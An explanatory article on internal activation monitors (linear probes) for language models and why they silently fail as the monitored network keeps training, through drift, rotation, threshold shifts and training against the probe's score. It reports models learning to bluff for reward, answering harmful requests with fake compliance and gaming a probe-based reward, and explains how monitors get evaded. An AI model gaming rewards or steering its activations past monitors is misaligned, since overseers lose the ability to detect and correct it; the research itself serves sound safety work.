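# Keeping internal monitors valid while the monitored network trains

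## What is an internal monitor, and how can training make it wrong?

An internal monitor is a small classifier that reads a neural network's intermediate computations and raises an alarm when they indicate a property such as harmful intent or dishonesty. Most such monitors watch large language models, and most consist of a linear probe, one of the simplest kinds of classifier, and a threshold. Part of their appeal is that they cost little to run. The network already computes its internal values to produce an answer, so the monitor adds only a little arithmetic, whereas having a second language model read the same conversation can double the cost. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost of a language-model classifier. Its findings informed the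 monitors that Google runs on user-facing versions of its Gemini model.

Probes can also detect properties that never appear in the text. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) lists earlier probes that detect whether a statement is true, whether a model is being deceptive, and when a deliberately backdoored model is about to misbehave.

A probe is fitted to one version of a network, but developers keep training the network, and every update to the weights changes the internal values that the probe reads. A monitor that was accurate before a round of training may be inaccurate after it, with no sign of the error in its output.

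### Activations and the linear probe

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. The vector's length is the model's width, which is 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all language models, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. Probes usually read the residual stream at a single layer, often one near the middle.

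Write h for the activation. A linear probe computes a score

z = w·h + b

where w is a vector of weights as long as h, and b is a fixed offset. To find w and b, an engineer takes texts that already carry a label, harmful or benign, runs them through the network, records h for each, and applies logistic regression, a standard method that pushes the scores of harmful examples above zero and those of benign examples below. Tsatsos puts the requirement at a few hundred labelled examples. A conversation has many tokens, so the engineer also needs a rule for reducing them to one score. Tsatsos averages the activations of the last eight tokens of a prompt. In the simplest design that Kramár and colleagues test, the probe averages its scores over all the tokens. Some of their other designs take the highest score, so that a long harmless document does not dilute a short harmful passage.

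The vector w is a direction in a space of several thousand dimensions, and z depends only on how far h lies along it. If training moves the activations at right angles to w, the score stays the same, so a network can change a great deal without affecting its probe's scores. However, even a small shift along w can make the probe useless.

### Recall, AUROC and d′

The monitor raises an alarm when z exceeds a threshold. Recall is the share of harmful cases that trigger an alarm, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign cases that do. Lowering the threshold raises both, so the choice depends on whether misses or false alarms are worse. Kramár and colleagues pick the threshold that minimises a weighted sum of misses and false alarms on validation data, with the heaviest weight on false alarms in ordinary traffic. Logistic regression also has a default threshold of zero, where the estimated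 probability of harm is one half.

Two other measures leave the threshold out. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores above a randomly chosen benign one: 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The other measure, d′ (read "d-prime"), is the distance between the mean scores of the two classes, counted in standard deviations. When both classes have normally distributed scores with the same spread σ, a short argument connects the two. Subtract a random benign score from a random harmful one. The difference is itself normal, with mean d′σ and standard deviation σ√2, and AUROC is the probability that it comes out positive. Hence

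AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

Suppose a newly fitted probe gives benign cases a mean score of −2 and harmful cases a mean score of +2, both with standard deviation 1. Then d′ is 4 and AUROC is 0.998. With a threshold of 0, the monitor catches 98% of harmful cases and wrongly flags 2% of benign ones.

If the network then trains while the probe stays fixed, every activation may shift by the same amount, so that both classes score 4 points lower. Or the direction separating harmful from benign may rotate by an angle θ away from w. If the noise is equal in all directions, this rotation leaves the spread of the scores at 1 but shrinks the gap between the means from 4 to 4 cos θ. The rotation rows below assume that the midpoint between the two classes still scores zero.

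| Change in the network | Mean score, benign / harmful | AUROC | Recall at threshold 0 | False positives at threshold 0 | Recall if the threshold is reset to give 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2 / +2 | 0.998 | 98% | 2% | 95% |
| Both classes shift by −4 | −6 / −2 | 0.998 | 2% | almost 0% | 95% |
| Direction rotates by 30° | −1.7 / +1.7 | 0.993 | 96% | 4% | 87% |
| Direction rotates by 60° | −1 / +1 | 0.92 | 84% | 16% | 37% |
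| Direction rotates by 90° | 0 / 0 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 1% |

The shift makes the monitor useless without changing its AUROC. The rotations show that AUROC can also understate moderate damage. When AUROC falls from 0.998 to 0.92, recall drops from 95% to 37% at a false-positive rate of 1%, which is closer to what a busy service could tolerate. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) found the same problem in practice. When they moved probes between language models, recall at a fixed false-positive rate fell more than AUROC did.

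The cos θ rule is an idealisation, which Tsatsos derives and treats as a reference point. In Tsatsos's study, the probes kept somewhat more separation than the rule predicts when applied to distilled versions of the models they were fitted on.

### Why each network needs its own probe

Training determines where in activation space a network represents a concept such as "harmful", and the location depends on the random weights training starts from. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, showed this with small image autoencoders, networks in which an encoder compresses a picture into a short vector and a decoder rebuilds the picture from it. They trained the same autoencoder several times on the same data. The angles between the vectors for different pictures were nearly the same each time, but the coordinates differed.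 When they joined the encoder from one run to the decoder from another, the average reconstruction error rose from 1.58 to about 100.

Language models behave in the same way. Bakker and Louizos fitted probes on the activations of one model and applied them to another, using Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same width and number of layers. The probes did no better than chance. However, the models share the pattern of relations between examples. Bakker and Louizos rewrote each activation as a list of its angular distances to a fixed set of reference examples and fitted new probes to those lists. When applied to other models, these probes kept, on average, at least 85% of their above-chance AUROC.

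There is a mathematical reason to expect this. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, consider the last layer of a language model, where an output matrix Λ turns the hidden vector h into a score for each word in the vocabulary. Take any invertible matrix A, replace h by A⁻ᵀh, and replace Λ by ΛAᵀ. The two changes cancel, so the network produces exactly the same outputs as before. A probe with weights w now gives the wrong scores, and to recover the old ones its weights have to become Aw. Lee and Kondor also prove the converse: under mild conditions, two networks with identical output scores must differ at that layer by just such a transformation. (In theory the individual coordinates of the residual stream carry no special meaning at all. In practice this holds only partly, an exception that Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* provisionally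 attributes to Adam, a common algorithm for updating weights.)

Two separate training runs can produce unrelated coordinates. This is less of a problem within a single run, because each update starts from the current weights. Still, an ordinary training objective depends on outputs, and nothing in it holds the direction w in place. Tests of the network's outputs can't reveal that its probe has gone wrong either, since very different activations can produce identical outputs.

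### Four ways for a monitor to fail

In the shifted example, only the threshold is wrong. The probe still ranks harmful cases above benign ones, and moving the threshold from 0 to −4 fully restores the original performance. A threshold can be wrong even when the network has not changed. Tsatsos fitted probes on XSTest, a set of 450 safe and unsafe prompts that share alarming vocabulary, and set the threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe ones. On toxic prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench, the same threshold caught between 19% and 34%, but the probes still ranked those prompts above ordinary instructions with an AUROC of at least 0.944.

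AUROC alone does not detect this kind of failure. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, counts a fall of 0.05 in AUROC as a big drop. The 60° rotation meets that criterion, but the shift does not, even though it is far worse for anyone relying on the alarm. Duan also records calibration error, the mismatch between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, which a shift does change.

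In the rotated examples, the probe's direction w is wrong. The network still separates harmful from benign as cleanly as before, but along a different direction, so changing the threshold cannot restore the lost separation. A new probe fitted to the current activations would return to an AUROC of 0.998, so comparing the old probe with a new one on the same network is the natural test for this failure. Bakker and Louizos ran the equivalent comparison across models, using probes that predict from a partial solution whether a model will get a mathematics problem right. Probes fitted on GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, scored about 0.79 on it, while probes from other models missed the information those probes used and scored about 0.52, close to chance.

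Sometimes the new probe also does badly, possibly because the network has lost the information. Some networks hold little of it to begin with. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, Bakker and Louizos got an AUROC of only 0.68 from a probe fitted on a one-billion-parameter Llama model, against 0.96 from one fitted on the seventy-billion-parameter version. If training leaves a network with that little information, refitting will not help. But a linear probe at one layer can miss information that the network encodes non-linearly or spreads over several layers, so its failure shows only that the property is no longer linearly readable at that layer.

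The remaining way training may make a monitor wrong is by changing the network's behaviour until the examples that once defined "harmful" and "benign" no longer describe it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) started with a Llama model whose tendency to refuse harmful requests had been removed, and trained it to lower its score on harmfulness probes. In the versions selected for analysis, explicit refusals made up at most 1% of responses to harmful prompts. Instead, the model answered a request for a bomb-making tutorial with a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. Other responses looked like compliance but contained no usable instructions, or were simply broken text. The labelled data for fitting the probes came from an existing collection of 750 harmful and 750 benign completions, none of them written by the altered model. Those labels do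 not establish whether a response that pretends to comply is harmful or benign, so a probe can classify the old examples accurately while its output on the new behaviour means very little.

Several of these failures can occur together. A rotation usually comes with some shift, and a network that has learned new behaviour has probably also changed how it represents old concepts.

### Three sources of change

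The mildest cause is representation drift from training that doesn't use the probe's score. For example, when a developer fine-tunes the network on customer-service dialogues, its representations move as a side effect. Whether they move along w depends on how the new task overlaps with the monitored concept, and how far they move in practice is an empirical question.

A developer can also use the probe's score to train the network, hoping to make it behave better. One way is to include the score in the reward. In reinforcement learning, the network writes sample answers, each answer receives a numerical reward, and the update makes highly rewarded answers more likely. Subtracting the probe's score from the reward penalises answers whose activations the probe scores as harmful. A related method uses the score to label one of two answers as preferred, then trains the network on that preference.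 In both methods, the network receives only a reward or preference label for finished answers. The calculation of the update does not include w itself, so the probe's score influences the activations indirectly, through the outputs.

The more forceful route makes the score part of the loss, the quantity that training drives down by calculus. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* uses this route. For a single probe, the loss for each token is

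max(0, 1 + z)

averaged over all tokens in the answer, plus a penalty for straying too far from the original model on ordinary requests. In the running example a typical harmful activation has z = +2 and so incurs a loss of 3, and the loss vanishes once z is −1 or lower. As long as it is above zero, its derivative with respect to h is w. Every update therefore carries exact information about which way the activations must move to satisfy the probe. Two very different networks meet that demand: one that has stopped producing harmful content, and one that goes on producing it with activations on the benign side of the boundary. The same work cites earlier attempts to use probe scores in training, by one route or another, against toxicity, sycophancy, deception and hallucination.

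Unlike a uniform shift, either sort of pressure can move the scores of harmful cases without moving those of benign ones. A monitor has been evaded if harmful cases score lower than they did before, and degraded if harmful and benign cases have become harder to tell apart. Under the uniform shift of −4, the example monitor is evaded but not degraded. If only the harmful cases drop, from +2 to −2, their scores coincide with those of the benign cases, and the monitor is both evaded and degraded, with an AUROC of 0.5.

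This last case is also the clearest example of a silent failure, in which a monitor stops detecting its target while its output still looks normal. Suppose 10 of 10,000 requests are harmful. Before training, the monitor raises about 237 alarms, nearly all of them false. Afterwards it raises about 228 and misses practically every harmful request. Chance alone moves a count of that size by 15 or so, so nobody watching the alarms would notice the change. The uniform shift would cut the alarms to almost none, which an attentive operator might find odd. Duan concludes that when an update leaves a probe misaligned, the failure stays invisible until someone measures the probe again.

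### Five options

The simplest policy is to fit a probe once and leave it frozen while the network trains. This requires no further work, but the probe stays valid only if the network keeps representing the concept in the same place.

Refitting means adjusting the probe to the network's current activations. A retrained probe starts from scratch at set points in training, while a co-trained probe keeps its weights and alternates updates with the network. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* describes "continuously updated" probes of the second kind. The network takes one step with the probe frozen, the probe then takes a fixed number of steps on the network's new activations, and the cycle repeats. Both kinds of refitting can correct a wrong direction, but they can't recover information that the network has lost. If the labels are outdated, both will fit the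 probe to behaviour that the network no longer shows.

In a probe ensemble, the monitor combines the scores of several probes, for instance by averaging them or by raising an alarm when any score exceeds its probe's threshold. People use ensembles in the hope that a change in the network that defeats one probe will leave others working.

Finally, a developer can keep a held-out monitor, whose scores never enter the training signal. This removes deliberate pressure on that monitor but not ordinary drift, so the developer must still decide whether to freeze or refit it. These options can be combined. For example, a team might train against a co-trained ensemble and keep a separate, regularly retrained probe only for observation.

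## How well does a frozen probe survive ordinary training?

Ordinary training here means any change to the network that doesn't use the probe's score, such as further pretraining, fine-tuning on new data, or reinforcement learning with an unrelated reward. Published results for frozen probes vary widely. In one study, probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of further training. In another, a more elaborate kind of probe lost about 0.01 AUROC over more than a million steps. Much of this variation comes from differences in which property the probe detects, which token it reads, and whether the study evaluated the probe's threshold or only its ranking of examples.

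### Why nothing holds the probe in place

The freedom that Lee and Kondor proved for a network's last layer extends through the whole residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream through one set of weight matrices and writes to it through another. Choose a rotation R, multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by R, and multiply every matrix that reads from it by Rᵀ, the reverse rotation. The activation h becomes Rh, but for any reading matrix M

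(MRᵀ)(Rh) = M(RᵀR)h = Mh

so each layer receives exactly what it received before, and the network's outputs stay the same.

Suppose the stream has only two coordinates. A harmful prompt has the activation (2, 1) and a benign one has (−2, 1), so a probe with w = (1, 0) and b = 0 scores them +2 and −2. The next layer multiplies the activation by a matrix M with rows (1, 2) and (0, 1). Let R be a 90-degree rotation, with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). Then MRᵀ has rows (−2, 1) and (−1, 0).

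| | Activation, harmful / benign | Next layer receives | Old probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rotation | (2, 1) / (−2, 1) | (4, 1) / (0, 1) | +2 / −2 |
| After the rotation | (−1, 2) / (−1, −2) | (4, 1) / (0, 1) | −1 / −1 |

The next layer receives the same numbers as before, but the old probe now gives both prompts the same score. A probe with the rotated weights Rw = (0, 1) would score them +2 and −2 again.

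Real networks normalise the stream before each layer reads it, which limits the choice of R. Without normalisation, any invertible matrix would work, with its inverse in place of Rᵀ. RMSNorm, which Llama and Qwen models use, divides h by the root mean square of its coordinates, which depends only on the vector's length. Rotations and reflections preserve length, so applying them before or after this division gives the same result. This isn't true of a matrix that stretches some directions more than others. RMSNorm also multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, but the gains can first be absorbed into the matrix that follows. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which affects one direction differently from the rest, so the rotation must leave that direction unchanged. In a space of several thousand dimensions, either kind of normalisation still allows an enormous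 range of rotations.

Training does not necessarily use this freedom. The loss is flat along such a rotation, so the gradient has no component along it and plain gradient descent does not push the weights that way. The direction that encodes the probed feature mostly moves as a by-product of updates that also change the outputs. Because of the symmetry, nothing pushes the direction back afterwards.

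### Fine-tuning damages many probes, quantisation very few

Duan measured how well frozen probes survive updates that deployed models routinely undergo. The models were Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, small chat models from Google and Alibaba. Duan fitted linear probes for four properties of a prompt: whether it is harmful, whether it contains personal information, whether a model should refuse it, and whether it describes a high-stakes situation. Each property had up to 1,000 labelled prompts, and the prompts for the high-stakes probe came from templates. Each probe read the last token of the prompt at one of six layers, and Duan fitted five copies of each on different subsamples.

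Duan then froze the probes and applied twelve updates to the models. Five were forms of quantisation, which stores a network's numbers in fewer bits to save memory. Three were LoRA fine-tunes, which train small add-on matrices and leave the original weights unchanged. One was trained on general instructions, one on examples of refusal and safe behaviour, and one on rewriting text to remove personal information. Three more merged the same add-ons into the weights. The last used QLoRA to train a safety add-on for a quantised model. Some quantised versions of Gemma did not exist, which left 2,520 combinations, or cells, of model, monitor, update, layer and subsample. Every probe started with an AUROC of at least 0.75.

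Quantisation did almost no harm. Of its 840 cells, 16 (1.9%) lost 0.05 or more of AUROC, and none fell below 0.70, the level at which Duan counts a probe as unusable. Under LoRA, merged or not, 43% of cells lost that much, and under QLoRA 54% did. In each of these three groups, about one cell in seven ended below 0.70. Duan attributes the difference to quantisation aiming to preserve what the network computes, while fine-tuning has no such constraint. The rotation example shows that preserving outputs would not be enough to protect a probe, but quantisation also keeps the new weights close to the old ones, which leaves little room for rotation.

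The 1,680 fine-tuning cells are not all independent. They come from only four fine-tuning runs per model, and the merged cells mostly repeat the unmerged ones because merging an add-on barely changes the computation. The losses are also very uneven. The median loss under LoRA was only 0.037, and mostly the same combinations of monitor and layer failed across add-ons.

| Monitor | Median AUROC before | Median change in AUROC | Median change in recall at 1% false positives | Cells losing 0.05 or more | Approximate loss of d′ |
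|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | −7 points | 57% | 31% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10 points | 36% | 12% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | −12 points | 21% | 12% |
| Refusal | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3 points | 8% | 8% |

These figures pool all twelve updates. The last column converts the two AUROC medians using the formula AUROC = Φ(d′/√2) and is only a rough guide. Quantisation makes up a third of each monitor's cells but only 16 of the 768 large drops. So under fine-tuning alone, the privacy probes lost 0.05 or more in at least 344 of 420 cells (82%).

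Privacy probes lose the most, whether the loss is measured in AUROC or in separation between the classes. The order of the other probes depends partly on AUROC itself, which changes little while the two classes are far apart. Harmfulness and high-stakes probes lose about the same share of their separation, but harmfulness probes start with less and cross the 0.05 threshold far more often. High-stakes probes lose the most recall at a 1% false-positive rate, although their median AUROC falls by only 0.014.

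Very little of this damage came from the network losing information. Duan fitted new probes to the updated network in 42 cells, and the new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC.

### Large rotations with small losses

Tsatsos found that probes survived much heavier training. Tsatsos fitted probes to detect unsafe prompts on four pretrained base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each model. One was the developer's own chat version. The other was a distilled version that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 samples curated with R1, DeepSeek's larger reasoning model.

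The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one turned by 30° to 35° under distillation and by 17° to 34° under instruction tuning. Yet AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and −0.015 to +0.053 on the independent OR-Bench prompts. Tsatsos also tracked 38 directions built from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". Distillation turned most of them by similar amounts, so the rotation is not specific to safety.

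AUROC held up partly because the successors separate safe from unsafe prompts more cleanly than the base models do. A probe fitted to the successor always scored higher than the original probe had scored on the base model. Compared with these newly fitted probes, the old probes scored between 0.006 and 0.033 lower on the successors, which is not far from the median loss of 0.037 under Duan's LoRA updates. Tsatsos's eight comparisons do not show the long tail of badly damaged probes, but they used only 450 prompts, divided into eight groups for testing, and Tsatsos could not exclude a fall of about 0.045 for one of the distilled models.

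The distilled models' old probes also kept more separation than the cos θ rule predicts for these rotations. The rule predicts 82% to 86% of the separation that a new probe achieves, but the old probes kept 98%, 88%, 92% and 95%. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation lies at right angles to w, where it does not affect the score.

A small calculation shows when this helps. Suppose the class means differ by 4 along w, where the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and training adds a difference of 2.3 at right angles to w. The line between the means has turned by 30°, but along w the gap is still 4. A new probe can use both components, and how much it gains depends on the noise σ in the added direction:

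d′ of the new probe = √(4² + (2.3/σ)²)

If σ is 1, the new probe reaches 4.6. The old probe stays at 4, which is 87% of that, matching cos 30°. If σ is 3, the new probe reaches 4.07, and the old one's 4 is 98% of that. The cos θ rule assumes equal noise in every direction, but activations vary far more in some directions than in others. Rotating into a noisy direction increases the angle but barely changes any probe's performance.

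Tsatsos rightly treats this pattern as exploratory. It is based on four distilled models, and among the four chat versions, two probes kept less accuracy than the rule predicts. The angle also didn't predict which probes would lose accuracy, so measuring it can't replace testing the probe.

### Does more training do more damage?

A frozen probe seems to survive training that barely changes the network. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos also tested one model per family trained from the base by reinforcement learning alone. The cosine similarity between these models' activations and the base model's was at least 0.9998, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for the distilled models, and the probes' AUROC changed by at most 0.002. Tsatsos concludes that a network that has changed so little cannot test whether a probe survives change.

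Beyond that, heavier training does not consistently damage more probes. A LoRA fine-tune is a lighter intervention than distillation on 800,000 samples, but it damaged more probes. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports the fastest decay. The networks seem to be the study's small test models, which have eight layers and a width of 256. Dingeto trained them from scratch on stories generated from templates. The probes identified details of a story, such as a character's name or the place. After 1,500 further training steps, they did little better than guessing in all three runs.

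The new activations still contained the information the probes needed, since the probes regained their full accuracy when Dingeto fitted a linear map with a constant shift from the new activations to the old ones. A pure rotation recovered only about half of the lost accuracy. The drift therefore included some stretching and skewing, which the exact symmetry of a normalised network does not allow.

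Ordinary training can also remove information, at least when an artificial objective put it there. Dingeto trained Pythia-160M, a small open language model, with an added objective that made the presence of 64 common words easy for a linear probe to read. Newly trained probes then reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. After Dingeto dropped the objective and continued with ordinary language modelling, the AUROC of newly trained probes fell to about 0.84 within 250 steps and about 0.80 by 2,000 steps, close to that for a model that had never had the objective. Readability stayed flat throughout for words outside the set.

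Evidence from full-scale pretraining suggests that frozen probes stay accurate, with large reservations. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict whether a model would answer test questions correctly. They worked with OLMo 3 7B, an open model with published checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from throughout training. Their best probe was a small transformer that took the activations of every layer as input. Fitted at step 200,000, it had an AUROC of 0.764 there and 0.751 on the final checkpoint, more than 1.2 million steps later. On Apertus 8B, another open model, the equivalent figures were 0.781 and 0.743. A different design that added LoRA adapters to the network itself fell from 0.674 to 0.568 on OLMo. Liu and colleagues attribute this drop to the design's dependence on particular weights,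 which keep changing during training.

None of this shows that a frozen linear probe would keep working throughout pretraining. Liu and colleagues' linear probes reached only 0.58 on the checkpoint they were fitted to, and the study did not test them on later ones. Predicting correct answers may also be an unusually easy task for a frozen probe, since it can do fairly well by recognising hard questions, which tend to stay hard as a model improves.

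The number of training steps is therefore a poor predictor of how well a frozen probe still works. It is still unclear why Dingeto's probes decayed so quickly. Possible causes include the network's small width, its early stage of training and the fine detail the probes had to detect, but no study has varied one of these while holding the others fixed.

### What the probe detects

The property being monitored explains more of the disagreement. Duan's refusal monitor and Tsatsos's probes both use XSTest, and their results agree, with Duan's median change of −0.005 falling within the range Tsatsos reports. Most of Duan's large drops come from the privacy and harmfulness monitors, which use other data. The harmfulness probes were much more fragile than the refusal probes, although both separate dangerous requests from safe ones. They use different prompts and labels, so it is risky to generalise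 from a concept's name.

Duan's results only partly support the idea that fine-tuning damages a probe when it trains the behaviour that the probe monitors. In a smaller set of tests with three of the updates, harmfulness probes fit this pattern, losing only 0.017 under the privacy fine-tune and degrading mainly under the safety ones. But refusal probes held up well under fine-tuning on refusals, and privacy probes lost 0.13 to 0.15 under all three updates, including those unrelated to privacy.

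Duan's alternative explanation is that personal information is a fine detail of the wording, while harmfulness is a broad feature of the whole prompt. Fine details may occupy directions in which activations vary little, and training could displace those directions more easily. The rapid decay of Dingeto's probes for names and places is consistent with this, since those are also fine details. Nobody has yet tested the idea directly, for example by comparing probes for a broad and a narrow property that start with the same AUROC in the same network.

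### Which token and which layer the probe reads

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared how well probes at different token positions transfer between a base model and its post-trained version. Laubrock gave German texts to six such pairs of models and asked them whether a human or an AI had written each text. At every layer, Laubrock fitted a probe on one version and tested it on the other. Probes that read the tokens of the text itself lost at most 0.15 of d′ on average at any layer. At the last token of the prompt, where the network forms its answer, the average loss in the upper third of the layers was between 0.7 and 1.9. A loss of 1.9 would lower the AUROC of a probe that starts with a d′ of 3 from 0.98 to 0.78.

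Post-training mainly changes how a model answers, so this makes sense if activations at the text tokens mostly describe the text and those at the last token are used to produce the answer. In another experiment that supports this reading, Laubrock replaced one version's activations with the other's partway through the computation. From the middle layers on, the model's answers changed when the swap was made at the tokens after the text, but not when it was made at the text itself.

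The result for text tokens is less secure than the one for the last token. On two of the three collections of texts, most probes already had the highest measurable score, so a loss could easily go unnoticed. On the third, a set of short chat messages, the largest loss was 0.16. Laubrock also rescaled each version's activations by their own mean and spread before applying the probe, so the experiment tests only whether the direction survives. A truly frozen probe would also be harmed by any overall shift in the activations.

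Token position helps explain why Duan found more damage than Tsatsos. Duan's probes read the last token of a prompt in chat format, while Tsatsos's averaged the last eight tokens of a plain prompt. In 12 cells, Duan also fitted probes to the model's responses, and their AUROC fell by 0.082, compared with 0.030 for the prompt probes. But position can't be the whole explanation, because Duan's refusal and privacy probes read the same token and fared very differently.

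Depth alone matters less. Duan found losses at most layers, with QLoRA doing the most harm in the middle. Tsatsos found rotation at every layer, but AUROC never fell by more than 0.030 at any of them. In Laubrock's study, depth made a difference at the last token but hardly any at the text. How a study chooses its layers may matter more. Tsatsos picked the best layer for each model, as an engineer would, while Duan included all six layers, some with weak probes that few people would deploy. The same loss of separation lowers AUROC more for weak probes because they start on the steep part of the AUROC scale.

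### The ranking can survive while the threshold fails

Most of these results concern only how well probes rank cases. A monitor also needs a suitable threshold, and training can make the threshold unsuitable even when the ranking barely changes. On Tsatsos's base models, probes at their default threshold flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are benign. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68%, although their AUROC on OR-Bench, which measures ranking, had changed by at most 0.042.

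Liu and colleagues produced a similar gap by adding random noise to OLMo's weights. The higher noise level cut the model's average score on the test questions from 0.50 to 0.29. A probe fitted before the noise was added still ranked the questions with an AUROC of 0.76, but it predicted an average score of 0.46, so it captured only a small part of the drop.

The most worrying case comes from reinforcement learning with a reward that used no probe. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on logic problems in which it had to say whether a goal follows from given facts and rules. A program checked the model's proofs, but the model also earned reward for answering "derivable" without a proof. When that reward was too large, the model learned to bluff, calling nearly every problem derivable.

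Before this training, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a linear probe to detect whether a goal really was derivable. They then applied it unchanged to ten models that had collapsed into bluffing. Its AUROC was still between 0.92 and 0.99, but its scores for underivable problems had risen. At the original cutoff, it therefore classed 55% to 98% of those problems as derivable, the same wrong answer the models gave.

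In runs where the model ended up honest, including some where it had bluffed for a while, the original cutoff still classified 91% to 99.6% of problems correctly. Reinforcement learning alone therefore does not explain the failure. The probe's scores changed with the model's behaviour, possibly because a probe fitted on a mostly truthful model picks up both the truth and the answer the model is about to give. A monitor with a fixed cutoff would have failed just as the model began to bluff, and checking its AUROC would have revealed little of the problem.

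## Does it matter how the probe's score enters training?

In Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments, a monitor's cutoff failed even though the reward ignored the probe. When developers do train on a probe's score, the risk depends partly on how they use it. They can backpropagate a loss through the probe, subtract the score from a reward in reinforcement learning, use it to choose the preferred answer in a pair, or compute a reward by running the probe on a frozen copy of the original model. Only backpropagating through the probe directly teaches a network to produce the same text with different activations. The other methods work through the text the network writes. This gives the probe some protection, but models trained with these methods have still got past their probes, mostly by learning to write text that scores well.

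### Two terms in the gradient

Let πθ(y) be the probability that a network with weights θ gives the answer y to some prompt. Let R(y) be the reward for the task itself, sθ(y) the probe's score for the answer, and λ the weight of the penalty. The average penalised reward, summed over all possible answers, is

J(θ) = Σ πθ(y) [R(y) − λ sθ(y)]

The weights affect J in two ways. They determine how likely each answer is, and they determine the activations that the probe reads. Applying the product rule and the identity ∇π = π ∇log π gives

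∇J = E[(R(y) − λ sθ(y)) ∇log πθ(y)] − λ E[∇sθ(y)]

where E is an average over answers sampled from the network. The first part can be called the text term, since it makes answers with a high penalised reward more likely. The second part is the activation term. It holds the text fixed and changes the weights so that the same text scores lower.

Reinforcement learning for language models normally uses only the text term. Algorithms such as PPO and GRPO treat the reward as a constant and multiply it by ∇log π, so the update is the same however the reward was computed. It therefore doesn't directly train the network to change its activations while keeping its text the same.

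The loss in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* uses only the activation term, which differentiates the probe's score for an answer the network has already written. A network trained this way soon scores well on a frozen probe without behaving any better.

The rotations of the residual stream described earlier make the difference exact. Because they leave every output the same, the text term has no component along them, whatever the probe's score. The activation term usually does, because a rotation changes what the probe reads. (Adam rescales each coordinate of an update separately, so a small component can return in practice, but nothing aims it at the probe.)

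Preference training also uses only the text term. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the network trains on pairs of answers, a preferred one y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻. Each update moves the weights along

β σ(−m) [∇log π(y⁺) − ∇log π(y⁻)]

where σ is the logistic function, m measures how strongly the network already favours y⁺ compared with a reference model, and β sets how closely the network must stay to that reference. The probe only helps decide which answer is y⁺. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, use this route as well as a supervised one.

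With a frozen copy, the score depends on the text alone, so the activation term is exactly zero.

| Route | Text term | Activation term | Can drift in the trained network change the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss through the probe | Left out | Used | Yes |
| Reward penalty, probe on the network in training | Used | Left out | Yes |
| Preference labels, probe on the original model | Used | Zero | No |
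| Reward from a frozen copy | Used | Zero | No |

### Training can still select text that the probe misses

Suppose a network writes four answers to a coding problem. Each answer earns 3 points if it passes the tests, and the developer subtracts 3 if the probe flags it as cheating. A common training method then subtracts the average reward of the other three answers from each answer's reward. The result, called the advantage, multiplies ∇log π.

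| Answer | Reward | Average of the others | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution, not flagged | 3 | 1 | +2 |
| Wrong solution, not flagged | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Cheat, flagged | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Cheat, missed by the probe | 3 | 1 | +2 |

The same weights processed all four answers, so any difference between their probe scores comes from the text. The cheat that the probe missed gains as much as the correct solution. Over many updates, training can therefore favour the kinds of cheating that the probe misses.

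The derivation also allows for drift as a side effect of ordinary training. The text term doesn't push this drift toward the probe's direction, but it doesn't prevent the drift either.

A student project at Stanford shows how strongly training can select for a high probe score when that score is the entire reward. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, a puzzle about combining three or four given numbers to reach a target, where a program can check every answer. The probe read the activation at the end of the model's reasoning and predicted whether the answer would be correct, with an AUROC of 0.98. Used only to pick the best of 16 answers, the probe raised accuracy by 12 points.

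Yeung and Ramaswamy then used the probe's score as the reward instead of the checker. For about 30 steps, the probe's score and the true accuracy stayed close together. By step 99, the average probe score had risen from 0.45 to 0.99, which would suggest a model that was nearly always right, but accuracy had fallen from 0.57 to 0.32. A second run, starting from a model with no prior reinforcement learning, began to go wrong almost at once.

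Yeung and Ramaswamy attribute the collapse to giving the model "gradient access" to the probe, but the score entered training as a plain number, so the collapse did not require a gradient through the probe. Most of it seems to have come from changes in the text of the answers. By the end of the second run, every answer had the style that used to accompany correct solutions, so style no longer predicted correctness. Drift in the network could also have contributed, because the probe read a copy that was refreshed from the latest checkpoint each round.

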